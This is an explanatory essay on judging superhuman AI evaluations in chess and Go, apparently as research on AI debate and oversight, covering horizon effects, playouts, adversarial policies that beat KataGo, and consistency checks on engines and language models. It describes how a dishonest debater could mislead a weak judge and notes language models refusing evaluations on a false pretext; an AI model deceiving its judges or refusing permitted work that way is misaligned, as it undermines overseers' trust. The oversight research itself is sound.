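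The same researchers measured the difference in chess, using 30 puzzles from a book and 30 university students. The students played with written advice, which was either the book's solution or a description by OpenAI's o3 model based on the engine's analysis. Stockfish scored the final positions on a winning-chance scale, where the best possible result was 0.722. When the opponent always played the engine's top reply, students averaged 0.604 with o3's advice and 0.573 with the book's.

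In a harder test, the researchers tried up to three replies at each opponent's turn and continued with the one the player handled worst. The averages fell to 0.513 with o3's advice and 0.531 with the book's. This reversed their order, but the gap was small compared with the spread in students' scores. When o3 itself played with its own advice, it scored the full 0.722 in the easier test and 0.619 in the harder one. Trying more replies can lower a score but not raise it, so a plan that works against three replies may still fail against a fourth.

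### Stopping at a convenient moment

A dishonest debater can also mislead by choosing where the line ends. In the Elephant Trap, the debater could accept the challenger's reply, have White take the queen, and stop. At that moment White has won a queen and a pawn for a knight. The judge needs to see the next few plies to learn that Black wins the queen back.

Engines have gone wrong in this way without anyone trying to deceive them. A search has to stop somewhere, and Berliner observed that anything the static evaluation fails to detect at that point has no effect on the program's choice. Programs therefore extend the search through captures and similar moves until the position is quiet, but they can still miss a danger that comes from a move this extension leaves out. Berliner called the resulting errors the horizon effect.

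*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells one of Berliner's examples in modern notation. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. The program, playing White, searches three plies and then looks only at captures. Its search finds that if the bishop retreats to b3, Black wins it by pushing a pawn to c4. So the program first gives up a pawn with 1.e5. In the line it searches, Black captures the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which uses up the three plies. Pushing the pawn to c4 is not a capture, so the search misses the threat, and the program evaluates the line as losing only a pawn. After Black actually captures the pawn, the bishop is still in danger, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

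The error can also make a position look too good, which matters more for positional claims. In another of Berliner's examples, White wants a knight on the central square e5, but Black can drive it away at once by moving a pawn to d6. A five-ply search selects a line that exchanges pawns and rooks first, so that the knight reaches e5 on the last ply. The static evaluation then counts it as a strong knight, although it will have to leave on the next move. A judge who looked only at the final position might well agree with that evaluation.

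Searching deeper moves the horizon but doesn't remove it. One early remedy was to extend a new principal variation by two plies and check that its advantage remained. Berliner pointed out that this catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and that it is fairly easy to construct an example of the problem for any given depth. The old examples are now easy for programs, though. Friedel writes that today's programs need only a second or two for a position in which many programs of the 1980s gave away four pawns, and the win, trying in vain to save a rook.

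### Why the line keeps changing

A person watching an engine search will often see the principal variation change. Engines usually search to one ply, then two, then three, and so on. Marsland explains that each new search retraces the best line from the previous one and extends it by a ply. The engine then checks the alternatives, at first only to confirm that they are worse, which takes less computation than finding their exact values. If one is better, the engine searches it again and displays a new line.

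The displayed line can also be shorter than the search behind the evaluation. Engines keep a table of positions they have already searched, and when a line reaches one of them, the engine can reuse the stored value instead of searching the position again. The displayed line may then stop at that position.

A change of line is weak evidence that the earlier evaluation was wrong. In quiet positions several moves may be almost equally good, and the engine can switch between them while its evaluation stays near +30. If the evaluation drops from +30 to −200, the deeper search has probably found a tactic that the earlier one missed, and the engine can usually show it in a few moves. Penalising every change of line in a debate would punish an honest debater for looking further ahead.

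A better rule would let either debater extend the line whenever they disagree about its final position. Extending the line would settle the Elephant Trap in a few plies and expose the misplaced knight on e5 in one. But after 6.e3, the debaters could keep reaching positions where White is only slightly better until they had played out the whole game.

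## Can playing the position out settle the dispute?

A club player who can't tell whether White stands better can still see who wins the game. Irving and colleagues used this fact to introduce debate, with an example from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. A person has to be roughly as strong as AlphaZero to judge a Go move it recommends. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first copy can answer, and the two can go on until the game ends, when even a novice can see which side has the higher score.

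This is a debate in which the rules of Go, rather than a judge, decide the winner. One copy defends the move, the other attacks it, and neither has to explain anything. Irving and colleagues saw AlphaZero as an example of this kind of debate, and its strength made them more confident that debate could work at a superhuman level. In theory, the method can settle a very wide range of questions, as the PSPACE theorem shows. A dispute about a chess position can always continue to a result, but most questions outside games have no final score.

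### What one game proves

Between perfect players, a single game would reveal the position's true value. Real players make mistakes, so the result depends on how they play as well as on the position. Suppose White has a won position and a 1% chance of throwing the win away on each of the next 40 moves. White gets through all 40 without a mistake only 67% of the time. In the other games, Black may draw or even win, even though the evaluation favouring White was right.

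Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can watch two professionals play one game and conclude that the winner is probably the better player. That inference assumes a fair starting position. Treating a playout's result as evidence about the position instead requires assuming that the players are equally strong.

If the players may differ in strength, each should play both sides of the position. Suppose engine A scores 70% against engine B when A has White, and 52% when A has Black. White then scores 70% in the first set of games and 48% in the second, an average of 59%. A judge who saw only the first set would overestimate White's score by 11 percentage points.

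### Why a long game is easier to check than a long proof

In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can't tell which step is wrong. A chess engine has less trouble finding the error in a line of play, because it can evaluate every later position in the same way as the first. Suppose one debater claims that White is winning, while the challenger's engine evaluates the position as level. After White's next move, the challenger can use the engine to evaluate the position after each legal reply and play the reply that scores best for Black. The challenger can therefore use the same kind of judgment to reject the claim and to choose moves against it, without having to explain that judgment.

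If the position is a draw, Black always has at least one reply that keeps it drawn, whatever White plays. The flaw in White's claim is therefore still there after every move, but the challenger has to find it again each time. Suppose that only one of 35 replies holds the draw at each of Black's next five turns. A challenger who picked replies at random would find all five about once in 53 million attempts, while an engine with a 90% chance of finding each one would find all five 59% of the time. Checking random steps of a long proof is like picking replies at random. A playout between strong engines is closer to the second case, which makes it a good candidate for the restricted kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano hoped to find.

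This advantage depends on the engine judging the later positions well too. Two engines that make different mistakes can exploit each other's, but two copies of one engine make the same ones. If both copies wrongly evaluate Black's only saving reply as hopeless, Black won't play it unless the search goes deep enough to correct the error. White then wins, and the judge sees a finished game that seems to confirm the false claim.

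### How many games it takes

On the Lichess curve, an evaluation of +100 corresponds to a score of 59% for White, and a level position to 50%. One game is therefore weak evidence of which evaluation is right. If no games end in draws, a judge who thought both evaluations equally likely and then saw White win should raise the probability of +100 only from 50% to 54%.

More games help because chance results tend to cancel out. The standard error measures how far an average typically strays from its true value by luck. For a true score of 59% without draws, the standard error over n games is about 0.492/√n. A common standard is to ask for a gap of at least two standard errors, and the gap between 59% and 50% is 0.09, so the number of games needed is

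n = (2 × 0.492 / 0.09)² ≈ 120

A typical result would be 71 wins and 49 losses. But a position with an expected score of 59% will score below that about half the time, so a 120-game test would miss the advantage about as often. About 250 games would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The quiet position after 6.e3, evaluated at +30, is much harder to test. Its expected score on the Lichess curve is under 53%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 1,300 games.

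Engines can play 120 games in four hours on one machine, at one second a move and 120 plies a game, and the judge only has to read the results. But the debaters should agree on the number of games beforehand, because a debater who could stop whenever the score looked favourable could make a level position appear better for White.

Draws make the results vary less from game to game, so if White still scores 59% but 60% of the games are draws, about 45 games are enough. But draws usually also pull the score towards 50%. If a small advantage leads to 4 wins, 95 draws and 1 loss in every 100 games, White scores 51.5%, and it takes about 220 games to distinguish that from 50%. A larger advantage is easy to confirm between engines. An evaluation of +1.00 on Stockfish's scale means a 50% chance of winning, so White would fail to win any of ten games only about once in a thousand tries.

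Draws also make it unclear what the debaters disagree about. If the true value of the position is a draw, two perfect players would draw every game, whether an engine gave it +30 or 0. An evaluation of +30 is then a claim about how often imperfect players will make mistakes, so the match result depends on who plays. Between two club players, the favored side may win somewhat more games than it loses, while two strong engines may draw almost every game, and neither result refutes the other.

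The formula also assumes that the games are independent. An engine with fixed settings on a single processor core may play the same game every time, and repeats of a game add no information. Suppose the 120 games consist of 12 different lines, each played ten times with the same result. The judge then has only 12 independent results, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a difference of nine points.

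The debaters can vary the games by starting from different replies or choosing at random among moves with nearly equal evaluations. But if they add poor moves to get more variety, they are testing a different position. Playing more games also won't remove an error that both players share, because the error can affect every game in the same direction.

### When the judge takes a side

The judge could also play the disputed position against the engine that evaluated it, taking the side the engine prefers. A win would be strong evidence that this side stood much better, since a weak player has almost no chance against an engine from a level position. A loss would show very little, because weak players often lose from winning positions.

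Handicap games show how large an advantage has to be before a weaker player can use it. The stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so there is no dispute about who stands better. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14. A player with that rating has an estimated one in 1.3 million chance of beating it in a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish lost two games out of four. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win once.

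These results are rough. Two wins in four games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. But the difference between the queen and rook results is much too large to be luck.

On the beginner's scale, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal attributes the much worse results with an extra rook to its starting place in the corner, where it does little until late in the game. Early on, the human is in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time the extra rook comes into play, Stockfish has usually won back most of the difference. The best plan was to avoid serious mistakes and trade pieces. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. After both sides trade all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with.

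Stronger players can lose with an extra rook too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 such games by players rated from 1900 to 2463, who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. A version of Leela adapted for handicap games played at blitz speed and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, which is calculated from Stockfish's analysis. Some players lost with an accuracy above 90%.

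The result also depended heavily on thinking time. In blitz games with the same handicap, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In a slow game, by Leela Chess Zero's estimate, a player rated about 2400 would score 50% with an extra rook. Between strong engines, the one with an extra rook would win almost every time.

A handicap is worth less to weaker players. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster). He found it was worth about 600 in his own games with students. He would put it at perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, because children give away pieces so often that one more makes little difference.

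The result also depends on the engine. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight, according to the title of a news report in the *‘AI chess’ directory*. The Spectator Australia reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to a version of Leela tuned for playing without a knight, in a series of blitz games where he had the same advantage.

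Part of the explanation may be what each program assumes about its opponent's play. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* suggests that an engine that assumes perfect replies chooses badly when it is far behind, because every move loses against such replies. Leela's handicap versions assume a strong but fallible opponent, so they can choose moves that invite mistakes. With an extra rook, another contributor, rated around 2100 in fast games on Lichess, beat Stockfish 16 on the first attempt and thought Stockfish was not designed for such games.

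A weak judge can learn almost nothing about an evaluation of +100 by playing the position out against Stockfish. A player rated 1100 would lose nearly every game, whether the position was +100 or level. Games against people of the judge's own strength would better distinguish the two positions, but they would measure only how much the advantage helps club players.

Go provides an even clearer case of a very strong human losing a winning position. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, starting each with two extra stones. According to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the third game, with a 99% chance of winning. He avoided complicated fighting in that game and won by 11.5 points, taking the match 2–1, but he had lost one of the first two games with the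 same two-stone advantage.

But Shin had lost the first game with the same handicap. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that KataGo's unexpected third move upset his preparation and that KataGo took control after a slight mistake by Shin at move 90. A judge who saw only that game might have doubted the 99%, though the result came from Shin's mistakes.

### Won positions that a superhuman program loses

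In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that a superhuman program can also lose from positions it should win. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the second program beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

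The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by exploiting positions that KataGo misjudges. In a typical defeat, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss.

Two copies of KataGo would have been unlikely to expose this weakness by playing each other, since KataGo learned the game by playing itself, using over 15,000 GPU-days of computation. Professionals and enthusiasts had analysed games with it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

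The finding bears on debate because Irving and colleagues hoped that training debaters against each other would lead close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Idealised versions of self-play provably do this and produce a strategy with no weakness for an opponent to exploit. KataGo shows that self-play can produce a superhuman player that is still far from that ideal.

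People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. Anyone judging the starting position by that result would have wrongly concluded that nine extra stones were not enough to win.

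KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of the kind it had misjudged. By May 2023 the original attacker was losing consistently, with no wins in 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After more training, however, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued and expanded. The second trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's older network design. The table shows how attackers trained against each version did.

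| Version under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, extra training | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more extra training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more extra training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
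| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, the defender reliably beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096 visits.

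Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. Human players would see only slight differences between them and find each about as easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program against any fixed attack took little computation, but the defence didn't carry over well to new variations. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only opponents of its own strength that choose moves the same way may never explore the positions it misjudges.

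The weakness appears to have lasted. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by exploiting a known flaw, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His remarks, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), are one player's account, not a measured win rate. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing the attack in other games.

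In a debate, a weakness like this would let a dishonest debater win playouts from lost positions. The debater would only need to know what the opponent misjudges, and training that rewards only winning encourages debaters to look for this. The judge would see a series of legal games, all won by the debater who made the false claim. If the debaters swapped sides, the same one would win with either colour, which would give the judge a clue.

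Another check is to have other players take over the disputed position. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so replacing KataGo with an amateur could reverse the result. Another program is a less reliable replacement if it learned in a similar way. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, without training against either, and human players have used the same weakness to beat both. In chess, Stockfish and Leela are the obvious pair for this test, but they are not fully independent and may share some blind spots.

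## What do consistency checks catch, and what do they miss?

Playing a position out can take hundreds of games, and engines that share a weakness may all misjudge it. A quicker test is to compare two evaluations from the same engine that should agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a beginner can see this without knowing which side stands better. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea into a general method for finding mistakes in systems that outperform the people testing them.

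### Proving a mistake without knowing the answer

A consistency check relies on a rule of this form:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers. Whenever the questions satisfy the relation P, the true answers must satisfy the relation Q. The tester asks the model the questions and checks whether its answers satisfy Q. The tester doesn't need to know the true answers, but a person must be able to verify both relations.

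The men's 100-metre world record, for example, can't be slower in 2036 than in 2032. A model that predicts 9.50 seconds for 2032 and 9.55 for 2036 has made at least one mistake, even though nobody will know either record for years. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 strongly violated rules of this kind in 8 of 50 sets of forecasts.

When a rule requires two evaluations to be equal, the gap between them also gives a minimum size for the error. Let an engine give evaluations a and b to two positions that have the same true value v. Then

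|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|

so at least one evaluation is wrong by half the gap or more. If the engine gives +0.6 and 0, one of the two is off by at least 0.3. The check can't tell which, and both may be wrong. Finding out takes other evidence, such as a deeper search or, when few pieces remain, a tablebase (a database of exact results).

### Four checks for chess

The first check uses forced moves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a position in which White has the king on h1, the queen on c8, a rook on f1 and pawns on a4 and d5. Black has the king on g8, the queen on g3, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g6 and h7. White's queen is giving check, and Black's only legal move is king to g7. A forced move can't change who is winning, so the evaluations before and after it should match.

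The second check turns or reflects the board. If White has a king on e3 and a rook on a1, and Black has a king on e6 and a bishop on c8, a half turn moves White's king to d6 and rook to h8, and Black's king to d3 and bishop to f1. Every piece attacks the same things as before, so the value can't change. Quarter turns and reflections also preserve the value, which makes seven equivalent boards besides the original. The check works only without pawns, which move in one direction, and without castling, which requires the king and rook to be on their original squares.

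Swapping the colours is a check that works for any position. Each white piece becomes black and moves to the mirrored rank on the same file, each black piece becomes white and moves the same way, and the other player is to move. In the quiet opening position after 6.e3, White's pawn on e3 becomes a black pawn on e6. An engine that gave White +30 before the swap should give −30 after it, because Black has the advantage that White had.

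The last check compares the engine's evaluations before and after its recommended move. In the same opening position, the engine recommends moving Black's bishop to e7. Its evaluation of +30 already assumes the best play by both sides, so it should stay close to +30 after that move. Some drift is normal because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimated the drift at about 1/N when N plies remain, or roughly 0.01 with 80 plies to go on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and they ignored gaps that small.

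### Contradictions in Leela's evaluations

Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela, which searched 400 nodes (roughly, positions) for each evaluation, far fewer than in tournaments but enough for superhuman play. Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, giving each side a king and the same three other pieces.

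The researchers found gaps above 0.25, or 12.5 percentage points of expected score, in 0.6% of the pawnless positions (about 1,200), 0.2% of the recommended moves (about 800), 0.05% of the forced moves (about 200) and 0.01% of the colour swaps (about 40). The pawnless rate is not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers took the largest gap among several versions of each board, which gave each position more chances to fail.

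One of the failures would have lost Leela the game. In a position from master play, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0% because the move let White force mate. Leela evaluates a position by evaluating the best move it has found, so both figures are estimates of the same rook move and they can't both be right. The 68% might still have been a fair estimate of Black's chances in the original position if Black had a better move.

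More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. The share of recommended moves that produced a gap above 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one node to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. If the fastest of these trends continued, a hundredfold reduction would take about 160 times as much search.

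Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find the worst errors. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest gaps, exchanges pieces between them and makes small random changes. At 1,600 nodes, 0.01% of 50,000 random positions had a gap above 0.75, compared with 0.09% in one run of the genetic algorithm and 0.2% in a second. The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling, but this matters little to someone looking for serious mistakes.

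### Stockfish at equal strength

The researchers then tested Stockfish 15.1 with each of its two evaluations, the neural network and the older handwritten formula. They set the amount of search so that each version scored about 50% against Leela at 400 nodes. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the network and about 4.1 million with the handwritten formula. The table shows how often each engine's gap exceeded 0.25, and its last column gives the results for the handwritten version limited to 81,000 nodes.

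| Check | Leela, 400 nodes | Stockfish, network, 81,000 | Stockfish, handwritten, 4.1 million | Stockfish, handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Colour swap | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Stockfish's higher rates are partly due to the scale. After conversion, Stockfish gives a value of 1 to any sufficiently large advantage, while Leela gives it only for a forced mate, so the same disagreement looks bigger in Stockfish. The two versions of Stockfish are easier to compare. The handwritten formula was more consistent than the network when the two versions were equally strong, but not when both searched the same number of nodes. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than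 on the quality of the evaluation.

All of this involved very little search for Stockfish, which searches 81,000 nodes in under a millisecond on the most powerful hardware.

### Whether the contradictions are bugs

Software testers have used such checks for decades under the name metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a response to the oracle problem, the difficulty of testing a program when nobody knows the correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in a 1998 technical report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020).

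In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023), Manuel Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 for consistency on more than 40,000 positions. Some of their rules were similar to those of Fluri and colleagues, and another replaced a piece with a better one. They reported "non-negligible deviations" for every rule.

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, repeated the study in 2025 and got the same results under the same conditions. But those conditions included a search of only 10 plies, and many of the positions were random arrangements, endgames or mating problems. The researchers interviewed four titled players, who all considered 10 plies too few for any purpose. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, with a search of 20 plies, left-right reflections broke the rule in an average of 3.4% of cases across the thresholds tested, and almost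 never when the threshold was above 30 centipawns. Depth alone did not explain the improvement, since searching 20 plies instead of 10 on the original mix of positions made colour-swap failures somewhat more common.

The researchers also found that one cause is the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, which affects which lines the program examines first and which it skips. They made the program list moves in matching order for a position and its colour-swapped twin. At 10 plies, this eliminated over 95% of the differences in random positions and 64% of those in Lichess positions. At 20 plies, it eliminated only 10% and 5%, though it made about half of the differences small. They concluded that the contradictions are "a feature, not a bug", because forcing a consistent order would slow the program down without making it play better.

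That conclusion is sensible for Stockfish's developers but less reassuring for a judge. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 gave White +0.66 at 20 plies. It should have given the swapped position −0.66, but it gave −2.17, a decisive advantage instead of a slight one. At 19 and 21 plies the two evaluations agreed within the researchers' tolerance. The program was working as intended, but anyone who stopped the search at 20 plies would have had at least one evaluation wrong by at least three quarters of a pawn.

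In each of 200 realistic positions, Martin and colleagues found a search depth beyond which the rule held. A judge who sees a contradiction should therefore first ask for a deeper search. These results apply to Stockfish 15 and 16, but the current version is 19.

Hu and colleagues ran the newest repeat of the test on language models instead of engines. They gave six models from late 2025 pairs of equivalent positions and counted a pair as consistent if the evaluations were within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. When pawnless positions were paired with their 180-degree rotations, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of 500 pairs. Many answers showed that the model had misread the board. The six models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, and in 818 of these cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true.

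Refusals can also make a model look more consistent than it is. DeepSeek Chat had an average gap of 997 centipawns on the turned boards, compared with 2,531 for GPT-5.1. But the average left out every pair in which the model refused to answer or claimed a forced mate, so DeepSeek's figure covered only 32 pairs. Of all 500 pairs, DeepSeek was consistent on 8 and GPT-5.1 on 14.

### Consistent and wrong

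A program that scores every position as equal passes all four checks, even though its scores contain no information about chess. It gives 0 before and after a forced move, 0 on every rotated board, and 0 after any move it recommends. Swapping the colours should reverse the sign of the score, and −0 equals 0.

Other bad engines pass some of the checks and fail others. The table shows different distortions of the output of an imaginary engine that is perfectly consistent and gives its evaluations from White's point of view. The last row instead shows a program that only counts the pieces on the board.

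| How the engine sets its evaluation | Rotation or reflection | Colour swap | Forced or recommended move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Triples every advantage | passes | passes | passes |
| Adds 150 for White | passes | fails by 300 | passes |
| Adds 150 for the side to move | passes | passes | fails by 300 |
| Counts the pieces | passes | passes | fails when the move is a capture |

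Consistency checks catch errors that depend on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the pieces or whose turn it is. They miss errors that stay the same under every change the tester makes. For example, an engine that overrates bishops will still overrate them when the board is rotated.

Averaging can make an engine's evaluations consistent without making them accurate. Suppose a pawnless position is a draw, and an engine gives its eight rotated and reflected versions evaluations between +0.5 and +0.7, with an average of +0.6. A programmer could make the engine evaluate all eight versions and report the average. It would then give +0.6 for each version and always pass this check, but it would still be wrong by 0.6.

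Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies independently between versions, by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but it doesn't reduce the part they share. Averaging can therefore greatly improve the consistency score with almost no gain in accuracy.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They adjusted a language model's forecasts for logically related questions to remove contradictions, for example between a question and its negation. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. The paper also describes the forecasting version of the always-equal engine, a model that passes the negation and paraphrasing checks by answering 50% to every question.

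A wider set of checks would expose that model. If it gives 50% to event A, and 50% to B if A happens, it should give 25% to both happening, but it gives 50%. The chess engine that rates every position as equal has a similar weakness, which the four checks don't test. When White can give checkmate in one move, the engine still rates the position 0, although the checkmating move leads to a finished game worth 1. Comparing its rating with that one result, which everyone accepts, is enough to expose it.

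In principle, enough comparisons of this kind would determine every evaluation in chess. If an engine gave each finished game its actual result, and every earlier position the value of the best position the player to move could reach, all its evaluations would be correct. Each recommended-move check only compares one position with the position after the engine's recommended move, and ignores the other moves.

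*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines a consistency check with incomplete data in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and estimate the value of each situation. The check is the Bellman equation, which requires each value to equal the immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of the next situation. Only the true values satisfy the equation everywhere, but if the data leave out a situation that could follow, infinitely many wrong sets of values satisfy it exactly on the data that remain.

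Errors in the same direction also cancel out. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high violate the equation by 1 on average, the same as estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. In the researchers' experiments, training a program to directly reduce violations led to smaller violations but larger errors than another common method.

A chess engine could hide an error in the same way. It might give White +0.6 in a drawn position and let the evaluation fall by 0.01 after each of the next 60 recommended moves. No single change would look suspicious, but the first and last evaluations would differ by 0.6. A judge can catch this by comparing positions many moves apart, which comes close to playing the game out.

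Even so, consistency can be a useful sign of quality when nobody has optimised for it. Across the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, overall consistency correlated with forecasting accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlation varied a lot between individual checks, and on one set of questions the models that did better on the negation check were, if anything, worse forecasters. Hu and colleagues found that consistency on their other tests ranked the six models in the same order as agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two were swapped. This is probably partly because better models do better at most things. Training a model to pass the checks could break this link, as the adjusted forecasts suggest.

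### Using a contradiction in a debate

Contradictions are useful to a weak judge because the challenger can search thousands of related positions and show the judge only the pair whose evaluations disagree most. The judge then has to compare two numbers and confirm that the positions are equivalent, which a beginner can do with a chess set. Equivalent positions must have the same value under the rules of chess, so the judge knows that there is a flaw, whereas in an obfuscated argument the honest debater can only insist that there is one somewhere.

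The judge still needs to know which contradictions matter. At Leela's failure rate of 0.2% for recommended moves, a challenger who searched 400,000 positions would find about 800 examples against an honest opponent, but very few would involve the disputed position. A fairer rule would admit only contradictions in that position or the line that follows from it. Over 40 recommended moves, an honest debater using Leela would then have about an 8% chance of at least one gap above 0.25, if the failures were independent.

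Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose 1% of an engine's evaluations are badly wrong, and a check catches a tenth of those but never fails a good evaluation. An evaluation that passes still has about a 0.9% chance of being badly wrong, down from 1%. Fluri and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and warn against completely trusting a future model because it passes simple checks.

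Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule, which lets an opponent question saved copies of a debater, is also a consistency check. A copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate later moved into. A dishonest debater can settle every detail of the false argument in advance, but this gives the opponent a fixed argument to attack. If the debater leaves details unsettled, the answers may conflict, and the opponent can show this to the judge.

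In a chess debate, the opponent could ask one copy of the debater to evaluate the disputed position, another to evaluate it with the colours swapped, and a third to evaluate it after the recommended move. The copies must not see each other's questions, because a debater that saw all the questions could make its answers match. The colour swap would expose a debater that crudely adds 150 to White's score.

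Separating the copies doesn't help if they all follow a rule that passes every check. They can deny that White is winning by all answering 0, or exaggerate a small advantage by all tripling their honest evaluations. An opponent can challenge either lie by playing the position out, but not by looking for contradictions among these answers.

Cross-examination also does little to expose a wrong answer when that answer is the debater's actual evaluation. Separate copies of KataGo would all have reported the same 99% chance of winning to the judge shortly before a decisive loss.

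## How often are superhuman evaluations wrong, and how can anyone tell?

To catch a mistake that every copy of a program shares, researchers must compare the program's answer with one from another source. For chess endgames with few enough pieces, a computer can provide that answer by working out the exact result of every position. Researchers can hide the result from the engine and the judge, and count how often each is wrong.

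### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase gives the result, under perfect play, of every legal position with a certain set of pieces. Programmers build it by retrograde analysis, which works backward from the end of the game. The program first marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if the side to move can reach a position marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position marked as won for the opponent. It keeps applying these two rules until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

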